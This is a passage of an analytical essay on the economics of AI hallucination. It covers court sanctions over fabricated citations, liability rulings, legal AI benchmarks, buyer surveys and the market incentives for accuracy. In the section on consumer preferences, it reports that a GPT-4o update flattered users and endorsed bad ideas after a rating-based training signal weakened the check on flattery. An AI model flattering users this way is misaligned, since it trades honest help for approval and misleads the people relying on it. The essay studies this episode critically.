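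Penalties for guessing have also begun to reach the main rankings, where Kalai and colleagues wanted them. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro from version 4.0 of its overall Intelligence Index and added AA-Omniscience. MMLU-Pro was one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for "I don't know". The change had a limited effect on the ranking because AA-Omniscience was one of ten tests. GPT-5.5 went to the top of the index in April with 60 points, three ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, despite its 37 wrong answers per 100. Artificial Analysis now applies a stricter rule in a separate test of legal work that it runs with the legal software company Harvey. Graders check each memo or disclosure schedule against the case documents and give no credit to one that contains a material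 hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

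## Fabricated citations in court, and who pays for them

The second premise is that false answers harm the people who use the product. Courts are a good place to test this. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up the cases cited against them, and when a case does not exist, the judge often explains in writing what happened and who must pay.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*. A passenger sued the airline in New York over an injury, and his lawyers used ChatGPT to look for precedents because, they said, their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that they cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the passenger's lawyers defended them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin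 Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000, partly for citing the invented cases and partly for continuing to defend them. He also made the lawyers write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. The passenger lost his claim too, but that was because he had sued too late.

### What the rising count measures

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, runs *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions. Posts by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (*"AI Hallucination Cases," from Courts All Over the World*, 2025) and the programmer Simon Willison (*AI Hallucination Cases*, 2025) mentioned its size as it grew, as did a short web notice, *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, downloaded and analysed the whole list in October 2026.

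| Date | Cases in the database | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May 2025 | 87 | The Volokh Conspiracy |
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | Willison |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill AI |

The total rose about 25-fold in under 17 months, but some of that growth came from better searching. Charlotin's list gained 29 cases in one week of May 2025, while courts had issued only a little over 22 of its first 87 decisions in the whole previous month. Many of the 29 were probably older decisions he had only just heard about.

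A decision qualifies for the database if the court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing reference and found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation isn't enough. Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved, which he describes as a judgment call. A few early entries fit the rule loosely. One, from Manchester in May 2023, relies on a report in a law magazine, and it's unclear whether the court made a formal decision. In another, an electoral court fined a Brazilian lawyer for a submission that came with a fable he had written with ChatGPT.

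Charlotin asks readers to send him cases he has missed, so his list's coverage depends partly on who knows about it. It also depends on someone noticing the error and a judge writing about it. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, many decisions by American state trial courts never reach a searchable database. Lee (2026) keeps a separate British list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, which reached 100 cases in October, including suspected ones.

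Some of the 2,184 entries record only a warning, not a sanction (a penalty that a court imposes for misconduct during a case). Of the 587 American entries that involve a lawyer, Vaquill AI found 158 that included a sum of more than a dollar and 116 that included a professional sanction. The median sum, counting both fines and awards of legal fees, was $3,000.

The biggest gap in the data is that nobody knows how many court filings people prepare with AI, so a count of filings with invented cases can't be turned into a rate. Suppose litigants wrote 100,000 filings with AI in one year and courts caught invented cases in 500 of them, and the next year the numbers were 300,000 and 1,000. The count would have doubled while the rate fell by a third, from 5 in every 1,000 filings to 3.3. AI use is widespread. According to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without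 Lawyers*, Stanford researchers saw signs of AI in more than a third of the civil suits filed in 2026 in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, excluding debt collection. Signs of AI in the wording aren't proof, though, and the researchers' count doesn't show how many of those suits cited a case that didn't exist.

### A client who lost his defence

*Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* is a New York suit over trademarks and allegedly stolen goods. In June 2025 Steven Feldman, the lawyer for Affable Avenue, filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims. Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, checked the citations. He found at least 13 cases that didn't exist, and eight real ones that didn't contain the words Feldman had quoted. MacMull sent Feldman the list and asked him to withdraw the brief. Feldman asked MacMull to check his corrected draft. MacMull refused and told the judge,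 Katherine Polk Failla.

The rest of Failla's account in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* is mostly about what Feldman did next. She ordered him to explain why she shouldn't punish him. His reply included a passage about the scribes of ancient Assyria and a quotation that he attributed to *Mata v. Avianca* but that came from a law firm's article about the case. In August he offered the court another brief, which cited a nonexistent decision, *Himmelstein v. Comcast*. He had meant a different *Himmelstein*, which he and the other lawyers had cited correctly earlier in the suit.

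At a hearing that month, Judge Failla asked Feldman why a quarter of the cases in his first brief were hallucinated. Feldman corrected the figure to 14 out of 60. He said he had found cases through Google and a research service called vLex, then had AI programs review the brief three times. He hadn't fully checked the citations himself. Failla didn't believe all of this, but she noted that even by his own account he had submitted cases without reading them.

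On 5 February 2026 she entered default judgment against Affable, so it lost without the court considering its defence. She will assess the damages once the claims against the other defendants are resolved. An American court can do this because the law binds clients to what their lawyers do. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable's remedy is presumably to sue Feldman for malpractice. To win much, Affable would generally have to show that it would have done better with a competent lawyer, which means arguing the original case after all.

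Failla also gave MacMull 30 days to apply for legal fees from Feldman, because Feldman had acted in bad faith and dragged out the proceedings. MacMull had done much of the checking that Feldman should have done.

### The Sixth Circuit's order

A dispute over a 2022 fireworks show in Athens, Tennessee, led to several lawsuits against the city and then to three appeals. On 13 March 2026 the Sixth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, punished two lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, for fake citations in those appeals. Mealey's *6th Circuit Sanctions Attorneys $30,000 For AI Errors In COVID-Protest Appeal* (2026) put the amount at $30,000, while LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reported $15,000 each, plus the other side's legal fees and double costs.

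Judge John K. Bush's opinion in *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026) shows that LawNext had the fuller account. Each lawyer had to pay the court $15,000 as punishment. Together they also had to repay all the reasonable legal fees the city and its officials had spent on the three appeals, plus double their other costs. The court hadn't yet set those amounts, so the two lawyers owed at least $30,000.

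Mealey's headline also goes further than the opinion by blaming AI. The court asked the lawyers whether they had used AI and ordered them to produce a copy of every authority they had cited. They refused, arguing among other things that the order was void because the clerk had signed it, so the judges never found that AI was to blame. The judges listed more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations, leaving out anything that might have been a slip. One of the citations was to *Berg v. Knox County*, supposedly a Sixth Circuit decision on when a judge must step aside. The judges found no such decision in their own archive, and the only document on the research service Westlaw that mentioned it was the brief itself.

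Bush gives two reasons for the size of the fines. The misconduct spanned three cases, and smaller fines elsewhere had plainly failed to stop invented citations. The lawyers' records also counted against them. A Tennessee court had censured Egli in 2017 for a lack of candour, and a federal trial court had suspended Irion for five years in August 2025 for lying to it. A lawyer with a clean record who admitted the mistake would probably have received a lighter penalty, so the order is a poor guide to how courts punish ordinary mistakes.

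Unlike Failla, the Sixth Circuit did not penalise the client, because it had no evidence that he had taken part, but it observed that judges now viewed his cases with scepticism.

### How the loss is divided

Courts fined the lawyers in two of these cases and exposed Feldman to a claim for fees in the other. This supports the premise, since the lawyers were the ones relying on the tool or, in Tennessee, at least on citations nobody had checked. But most lawyers in the database seem to have paid the court little or nothing. Only 27% of the American entries involving lawyers include a sum of money. Social Science Space reported fines in about 19% of all incidents worldwide up to mid-December 2025, with most of the American fines below $5,000.

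When a lawyer cites a fabricated case, the opponent pays first and may get the money back later. The opponent's side has to search for the case, and becoming confident that it doesn't exist takes longer than finding a real one. To recover the money, the opponent needs a judge willing to award fees and a lawyer able to pay them. The Sixth Circuit's order includes a procedure for Irion and Egli to follow if they can't pay. When an award is paid, the cost shifts from the opponent to the person who used the product.

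Fabricated citations also burden the courts. In Tennessee, the judges and their staff had to verify every citation themselves, and Bush counts taxpayers among those who paid. Courts sometimes use AI themselves. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi case about limits on teaching diversity in public schools, in which a clerk had used AI to draft a judge's order. The order cited a nonexistent appeal decision and included statements from people who didn't exist. In October 2026 a higher court cancelled a later injunction and gave the case to another judge, so both sides have to repeat work they had already paid for.

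No developer paid anything in these cases. Courts hold the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for its contents, whichever tool she used. Bush quotes a California court's rule that a lawyer should personally read and verify every citation before it is filed, whether it came from AI or anywhere else.

Developers could still lose customers if court decisions showed which products invent cases, but most decisions don't. Vaquill AI found that only 117 of the 587 American entries involving a lawyer name a tool. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, 14 mention Claude, and about 30 to 40 mention a product sold specifically to lawyers. ChatGPT may appear most often because more lawyers use it. A law firm choosing between two products would learn very little from these figures about which is safer.

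### Who gets caught, and who buys

Penalties create demand for accuracy only if they reach, or at least frighten, people who could buy a more accurate tool. For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn took 114 American cases from Charlotin's database in October 2025 in which opponents or the court blamed a lawyer's errors on AI, and looked up the size of each lawyer's firm.

| Size of firm | Firms | Share |
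|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26 to 1,000 lawyers | 9 | 7.0% |
| More than 1,000 lawyers | 2 | 1.6% |
| Government | 2 | 1.6% |

Solo lawyers and small firms made up 90% of the total. This doesn't show that they are more careless, since Pfefferkorn counted firms and most American law firms are small. A fair comparison would need the number of AI-assisted briefs each kind of firm files. Large firms may also make the same mistakes but catch them before filing, because they can have a junior lawyer look up every case. These firms still pay for the errors through wages, which the databases don't record, and the total may exceed all the fines.

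The cases suggest that a shortage of money contributes. The lawyers in *Mata* complained of a limited research subscription. Feldman told MacMull he had cancelled his subscription to a legal research service after Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, bought it and the price became prohibitive. But he admitted that he could have used Westlaw or its rival Lexis at a bar association library and hadn't had time to go. Pfefferkorn describes the same pressures among small firms, which have too much work and too few people. Lawyers under these pressures would benefit from a reliable tool but may be the least likely to pay for an expensive one.

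People without lawyers are an even weaker source of demand. Pfefferkorn left them out of her sample, but the same download contained 160 cases involving them, more than the number involving lawyers. By October 2026 they accounted for 885 of the 1,492 American cases, or 59%. She argues that people who can't afford a lawyer naturally turn to free or cheap AI tools. In a Maine case from June 2023, one of the earliest in Charlotin's database, the court dismissed a complaint from a plaintiff without a lawyer over invented precedents and made the plaintiff pay the other side's fees and costs. Even after a loss like that, someone who goes to court once in her life isn't going to take out a subscription.

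But the people who buy the tools aren't necessarily the ones who pay the penalties. A large firm that has never been sanctioned may spend heavily because its partners have read about *Mata*. The court cases can show only that firms have something to fear, so we have to look at what firms buy to judge whether they respond this way.

### When the deployer or the developer pays

Outside court filings, a deployer can owe money directly to a person its chatbot misled. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could book at full price and claim the discount within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot.

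In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that Moffatt had no reason to think he should check one part of the site against another. With interest and fees, he received C$812.02. Moffatt's conversation with the airline's chatbot took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it made the airline cover a loss that its customer would otherwise have borne. An airline would have to face a great many such claims to justify spending much on accuracy, and few people go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars.

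The consulting firm Deloitte lost more. In 2025 its Australian branch wrote a report, under a contract worth about A$440,000, for the federal employment department on an automated system that penalises welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model, and repaid the last instalment of its fee. The business case for accuracy relies on a similar mechanism, in which suppliers of faulty work lose revenue. But the department had accepted and published the report before an outsider spotted the problem, and customers can't withhold payment for errors they don't notice.

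*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) tested whether an AI developer has to pay someone who never used its product. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it produced a summary in which the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the suit. The journalist soon found that the claim was false and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 the judge ruled for the company without a trial.

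She gave several reasons, each of which would have been enough. ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it could be wrong, and he hadn't believed what it said about Walters, so the output didn't count as a statement of fact. Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored that possibility, the standard he had to meet as a public figure. He had also suffered no loss. The reasoning on warnings could weaken the incentive to improve models, because a warning is much cheaper than a fix. The reasoning on negligence gives developers a little more reason to reduce errors, since the judge took into account OpenAI's work to do so. The case would also have been harder if a reader had believed the claim and repeated it.

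Later disputes haven't resolved the matter. Meta settled a similar suit by the activist Robby Starbuck in August 2025, so that case produced no ruling on liability. In Germany, a Hamburg court took a stricter approach in September 2025, issuing a preliminary injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok made a false statement about how the campaign group Campact is funded. Such an injunction forces a developer to stop a particular falsehood but doesn't compensate anyone for the harm already done. If courts elsewhere followed Hamburg and added damages, developers would start to bear losses that now fall on third parties.

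### Do sanctions deter?

Willison hoped the publicity around *Mata* in 2023 would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. Two years later he called that hope naive. Vaquill AI counted 4 American entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in just over nine months of 2026. Feldman knew about *Mata*, compared himself favourably with the lawyers in it, and cited another nonexistent case the following month.

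The fines are small compared with the value of the time a lawyer saves by not checking citations. Suppose checking a brief takes three hours that she could have billed at $300 each, and that an unchecked brief has a 1% chance of ending in a $3,000 penalty. Skipping the check saves her $900 and costs her $30 in expected penalties. The penalty would have to reach $90,000 before the fine alone made checking worthwhile. Courts occasionally go that high, and the largest American sum on the list is $110,204.38. Most lawyers probably fear losing clients or their licence more than the fine. But none of these risks will deter a lawyer who doesn't know that the tool invents cases, and Pfefferkorn found that many in her sample didn't know.

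Much of the punishment is for dishonesty after the filing. In *Fletcher v. Experian* in February 2026, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. A Colorado lawyer served a 90-day suspension after he discovered fake cases before a hearing, said nothing, and then blamed an intern. This gives lawyers a good reason to confess quickly but less reason to check their citations before filing, because a lawyer who promptly withdraws an invented case may face almost no penalty.

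The rising totals still don't prove that sanctions have failed, because the use of AI has grown so fast. The number of decisions may even have started to fall. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports research showing that cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* counted 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025, but both findings can be true if cases peaked in the first quarter.

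Part of the fall could come from delay, because recent decisions take time to appear on any list. Courts also take time to rule. Nearly eight months passed between Feldman's first brief and the judgment against his client, so decisions from the summer of 2026 partly reflect how lawyers behaved in 2025. If the fall is real, it would reflect deterrence only if lawyers are checking more. The models may also be inventing fewer cases, as their scores on factual tests would suggest, or judges may have stopped writing about an error that no longer surprises them.

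Some courts have tried to prevent fabricated citations with rules instead of relying on fines. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* mentions a 2026 change to one state's court rules that requires filings to include verification that the authorities cited exist and the citations are accurate. The federal appeals court that decided *Fletcher* considered requiring a certificate about AI use from everyone and decided against it. Another required one for two years from a single firm that it had punished. Federal rules already require lawyers to make reasonable inquiries before they sign, so a certificate mainly reminds them of that duty. Pfefferkorn would like every court to require a certificate, along with compulsory training, but she expects that some lawyers would sign it and file invented cases anyway.

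Strict checking rules make a more accurate model less valuable to lawyers who follow them. If a more accurate model cut the careless lawyer's risk from 1% to 0.1%, it would save her $27 a brief in expected penalties. A careful lawyer has to read every case whichever model she uses, so a better one spares her the work of replacing bad citations but not the three hours of checking. She might benefit more from software that speeds up the checking. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker, which he advertises on the same page as the database.

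## What businesses pay for accurate answers

A law firm that worries about AI inventing cases can buy a more accurate tool, pay junior lawyers to check everything, or ban AI from its court work. Only buying the more accurate tool rewards a developer for reducing false answers, so showing that firms fear errors doesn't establish the third premise, that buyers pay for fewer errors. Survey answers are weak evidence for that premise because people can complain about errors without spending anything. The tests that buyers run before choosing a product are better evidence, and their spending is better still, provided they are paying for accuracy.

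### What buyers tell surveys

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed people working on AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026. Inaccuracy was a highly relevant risk of AI for 74% of respondents, and cybersecurity was for 72%, though worrying about errors is part of the job for many of them. They also said their organisations were doing less about almost every risk than its relevance would suggest. Fewer people have been hurt by inaccuracy than worry about it. In a 2025 McKinsey survey, 30% of respondents had experienced a negative consequence from inaccuracy, more than for any other risk, according to CX Today's *McKinsey’s State Of AI*.

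*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted in May and June. Inaccuracy was among the risks their organisations were working to reduce, and the 6% of respondents whose organisations gained most from AI reported tackling more risks than the others. Reducing errors may have helped those organisations gain more, but companies with large AI programmes may also have more to protect and more staff to protect it. One in five respondents said running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, and such organisations may well choose a cheaper model over a more accurate one.

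The market research firm GWI, which sells neither AI models nor tools for testing them, surveyed business leaders in the UK. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* reports that 56% had made a major decision based on AI output that turned out to be wrong or misleading, and that 26% reported financial losses. Only 29% said they verified AI output most of the time, and 36% cross-checked it with a different AI tool. Asked who is responsible when such a decision goes wrong, 22% named the AI provider. (GWI does sell data about consumers, so it benefits if businesses conclude that they need better data.)

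Surveys by companies that sell remedies for AI errors tend to favour those remedies. Paligo (2026), which sells software for managing the documents that AI systems draw on, surveyed 411 business leaders. Its chief executive attributes most errors to bad documents. Seven in ten respondents said an AI application at their organisation gave a materially wrong answer or took a wrong action at least once a month, but only 14% reported a direct financial loss or an effect on revenue in the past year. About 20% measured the cost of each AI request, and about 16% measured the cost of reaching a verified answer.

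The second cost can be much larger. Among Paligo's respondents who had encountered errors, 51% said fixing a typical one took at least five hours of employees' time. At $60 an hour, five hours comes to $300 per error. Suppose one model costs $100 per 1,000 requests and makes two such errors in them, while another costs $200 and makes one. With the cost of fixing errors included, the first model costs $700 and the second $500, but a buyer who compares only the price per request will choose the first.

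Two other vendor surveys found a similar gap between wanting accuracy and checking for it. Graphwise (2026), which sells software for organising company knowledge, sponsored a survey in which 61.5% of respondents wanted citations in AI output, but only 35.7% of organisations had fully implemented checks on output before it reached users. DQ Channels' *QualiZeal HFS study exposes the enterprise AI trust gap* describes a survey of 101 American technology leaders that a software-testing company helped to run. Of these, 88% said they tracked accuracy, but only 15% had a testing method designed for AI. About half used methods meant for traditional software, which gives the same output for the same input.

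### What buyers test before they choose

The most convincing evidence would be a customer who turned down a cheaper or more capable model because it made more things up. Fortune (2026) quoted an executive whose account comes fairly close. He said his company scored every model on more than 24 measures for legal work, including citation accuracy and made-up quotations from cases, and gave Claude its highest-stakes work because it won on grounding and faithful citation. But he said this as Anthropic launched a set of legal products, and vendors usually choose satisfied customers to speak at launches. The company's choice also doesn't show that it paid extra for Claude.

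Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores* describes a 2025 study by the testing company Vals AI as the first in which several law firms and vendors jointly assessed legal AI on realistic work. One product, CoCounsel, scored 89.6% on answering questions about documents. But vendors chose which kinds of task to enter, so buyers couldn't learn how a product did on those its vendor skipped.

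The clearest case of a requirement is the rule against material hallucinations in the legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with Harvey. When Harvey launched the original benchmark in May 2026, Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) wrote in *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* that it would help firms measure the return on their AI spending. The two companies added the hallucination rule later because, according to Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, Harvey had studied which outputs lawyers preferred and found that hallucinations were a primary factor. That is a vendor's finding, but Harvey had a commercial reason to get it right.

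The test consists of 120 private assignments, five in each of 24 areas of law. In a public example, the model reads the contracts of a company that is up for sale and reports which of them restrict a change of owner. Three AI models, from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, judge each piece of work against a list of criteria. The main score is the average share of judges who find that the work meets every criterion, with a zero for any assignment that contains a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Smaller errors don't affect the main score. These are some of the results from early December 2026:

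| Model and setting | Main score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per assignment | Cost per assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (maximum) | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 | $7.33 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum) | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 | $6.35 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (maximum) | 11.1% | 91.5% | 0.05 | $1.92 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (maximum) | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 | $3.43 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (medium) | 8.1% | 90.5% | 0.03 | $2.49 |
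| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum) | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 | $39.84 |

Meta's Muse Spark met a larger share of the criteria than any other model in the top fifteen, but it came tenth. It produced about 200 material hallucinations over the 120 assignments, compared with about four for Astra for Law. A buyer who looked only at the criteria would choose Muse Spark, and the lawyers using it would then have to find those errors. Avoiding hallucinations isn't enough either, since GPT-6.2 Astra on its medium setting produced very few hallucinations and still rarely met every criterion.

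The rule may have changed which developer looks best. Artificial Analysis reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the first version of the test, which had no hallucination check, with 14.2%. Its successor, Fable 5.2, came thirteenth on the new version. The tasks and judges also changed, so the new rule may not explain the whole fall.

OpenAI uses these results to sell a product. Its *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* calls hallucinations "unacceptable in legal work", says that reducing them has been a priority for the product, and mentions a team of researchers dedicated to law. These are a vendor's claims about itself, and one of its comparisons is out of date. It says the best model from another company is Claude Opus 5.5, with 0.59 material hallucinations per assignment, about 20 times as many as Astra for Law. By early December, Alibaba's Qwen4 Max was on the leaderboard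 with 0.36, or 12 times as many as Astra for Law. Harvey also has an interest, since OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) names it among the customers able to build on the model. Even so, a developer wouldn't assign researchers to a problem and advertise the result unless it thought customers cared.

### What the money buys

Harvey, a specialist firm that sells AI tools to law firms, said in August 2025 that its annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million. But its subscribers are also buying secure storage, ready-made workflows and a way to search their own documents, so it's unclear from the revenue how much they pay for accuracy.

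Medicine is weaker evidence of what businesses will pay for accurate answers. OpenEvidence, a popular tool that answers American doctors' clinical questions with references to medical journals, is free to doctors and makes its money from advertising. Accuracy still has commercial value because doctors might abandon the tool if it often misled them, but advertisers pay for it in order to reach doctors.

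Prices show little premium for accuracy either. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI charged 20% less per token (the unit of text it bills for) for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, while promoting the new model's results in law. Customers may still value accuracy. When several developers compete, customers can get a better product without paying more, and the winning developer gains a larger share of the market.

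Contracts are more discouraging, because developers' standard terms generally make the customer responsible for checking the accuracy of output. Yet in 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI both promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over what their models produced, so developers will take on a legal risk when enough customers demand it. No similar promise about false answers seems to have become standard. A buyer with enough bargaining power could ask for one, or for a refund like the one Deloitte gave the Australian government.

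Insurance could put a price on errors. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. The policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but not if it had been 85% from the start, because it covers deterioration rather than hallucination as such. Other insurers have moved to avoid the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

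If an insurance policy excludes losses from AI errors, the business using the model bears them, so it has more reason to buy an accurate model, provided it knows about the exclusion. Covering these losses weakens that incentive when every customer pays the same premium. If switching models would cut a firm's expected claims from $8,000 a year to $2,000, the insurer saves the $6,000. The firm benefits only if the insurer tests the model and lowers the premium, which requires a reliable way to measure errors.

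### Customers who accept guesses

Some customers don't mind hallucinations. Jasper sells an AI writing tool to marketing departments, whose advertising slogans rarely need a source. Jasper's president, Shane Orlick, told Fortune (2023) that hallucinations were "an added bonus" because they gave customers ideas they wouldn't have had themselves.

Models that guess a lot have also been very popular. OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 800 million people used ChatGPT each week. Its main model then was GPT-5, which, like GPT-5.5 after it, guessed far more often than it abstained on AA-Omniscience. Errors on hard questions evidently didn't stop the product from growing, though this doesn't prove that users are indifferent to errors. Most people don't ask ChatGPT about Privy Council cases, and many use it to rewrite emails.

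Consumers may prefer a worse answer if it is more pleasant. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Before the launch, some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because users in a small trial seemed to like it.

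This case supports both sides. Users rated flattering replies highly, as the pessimists would expect, but public complaints then led OpenAI to reverse the change within days. The complaints came quickly because the flattery was obvious. A model that agreed with users a little too often might have kept earning good ratings. Some customers did want an agreeable model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, enough users objected that the company soon restored the old model for paying subscribers.

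### Whether "I don't know" would drive users away

In September 2025, the Sheffield lecturer Wei Xing responded to OpenAI's proposal that models should answer only when they are confident enough. In an essay carried by Live Science and Stuff, he accepts that this would reduce hallucination but thinks it would ruin the product. Tangermann reports that Xing expects people used to confident answers to leave if ChatGPT said it didn't know even 30% of the time. Xing also argues that a model needs much more computation to judge its own certainty than to guess, and that this would remain true even if computing became cheaper.

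The 30% figure is illustrative, and the real rate would depend on the questions and on how confident the model has to be. Everyday questions are easier than those in hallucination tests, so a model would need to abstain less often. The confidence threshold can also vary by product, since GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining when the prompt set no penalty for wrong answers. A model that isn't sure can also give its best guess and label it as one, which is less annoying than a refusal. OpenAI has since taken some of the risk that Xing described, by releasing GPT-6 Astra, which abstains more often than GPT-5.5 did.

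His point about computing costs is harder to dismiss, but it matters far more in some markets than in others. The consistency check from the experiment with four leading models doubles the number of answers the model must produce. If an answer costs two cents, the check adds $2 per 100 questions. A law firm would spend more than that investigating a single wrong answer. A company whose free chatbot answered a billion questions a day would spend an extra $20 million a day that it couldn't bill to users.

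The legal benchmark also casts doubt on the idea that fewer hallucinations must cost more. GPT-6.2 Sol made a fifteenth as many material hallucinations as Claude Fable 5.2 at about a twentieth of the cost. Raising GPT-6.2 Astra from its medium setting to its maximum more than doubled the cost and nearly doubled the main score, but the hallucination count didn't fall. The extra computation seems to have made the work more complete. (These costs are what a customer pays per assignment, and they leave out whatever the developer spent on training.)

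Speed is also a problem. Harvey says models can take many minutes to check and correct work that took seconds to write, which is too slow for a conversation. The company expects self-checking to be worth more as models take on longer assignments. A lawyer who has asked for a 40-page report is probably more willing to wait an extra ten minutes than someone asking a chatbot for a recipe. Xing's conclusion is about the incentives behind consumer AI, and he may be largely right about those.

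### Buyers who can't tell good from bad

Even customers who would pay for accuracy may not get it if they can't recognise it. Economists call this problem adverse selection. In 1970 George Akerlof described how it could ruin a market for used cars, where sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't.

Suppose a good legal research tool is worth $200 a month to a lawyer and costs $150 to supply, including the research that makes it accurate. A bad one is worth $80 and costs $60. If half the tools on sale are good and she can't tell which, a tool picked at random is worth $140 to her on average. She won't pay the $150 that the good supplier needs, so the good supplier leaves the market. Only bad tools remain, and she'll pay at most $80 for one. She and the supplier share a gain of $20 a month from a bad tool, when they could have shared $50 from a good one. A developer that foresees this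 has little reason to create the good tool.

Advertising doesn't solve the problem because a bad supplier can make the same promises. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* reported that legal research tools whose makers claimed to avoid hallucinations still produced them in at least one query in six. The buyer has to check, which can be expensive. If one tool gives a false answer 1% of the time and another 3%, and a lawyer needs half an hour to verify each answer, checking 100 answers from each tool will take her 100 hours, or $30,000 at $300 an hour. Even then, there is about a 22% chance that the worse tool will show no more errors than the better one. A firm with 1,000 lawyers can afford a larger trial, but a solo lawyer, like many of those in Pfefferkorn's sample of court cases, can't afford even this one.

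Comparing the accuracy of tools also gets harder as models improve. It takes far more checking to tell an error rate of 0.1% from one of 0.3% than to tell 10% from 50%. Yet the difference between 0.1% and 0.3% could matter a great deal to a hospital that asks a million questions a year, because it would mean 2,000 more false answers.

Shared testing is the obvious remedy, because one organisation can check the answers and thousands of buyers can read the result. This is the main economic value of AA-Omniscience and the Harvey benchmark. According to LawNext, Harvey thinks benchmarks gave early signs of progress in programming and could do the same in legal work. But benchmarks don't cover every product. The Harvey benchmark supplies the documents used to test models, while a firm's own results also depend on its files and how the software searches them.

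A guarantee could also help buyers identify the more accurate tool. If suppliers paid $1,000 for every false answer, a tool that is wrong 1% of the time would cost its supplier an expected $10 per answer, and one that is wrong 3% of the time would cost $30. Because the guarantee would cost less for the supplier of the more accurate tool, offering it would give buyers some evidence of accuracy. The standard terms, which make customers responsible for accuracy, don't provide this evidence.

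Programmers have less need of guarantees, because they know within minutes if code crashes or fails a test, and they can compare tools by how much working software each one produces. This applies only to faults that show up. A security hole may go unnoticed for months and then harm the people who use the software, not the programmers who chose the tool. The incentives therefore differ between markets and also within them, as this rough comparison shows:

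| Market | Who bears the error | How soon someone notices | Incentive to reduce false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated enterprise, such as law, medicine and finance | The deployer, along with clients, patients and opponents | Within minutes if a professional checks the source, otherwise after months or never | Strong where large buyers run tests or fear penalties, weaker where small firms can't afford to compare products |
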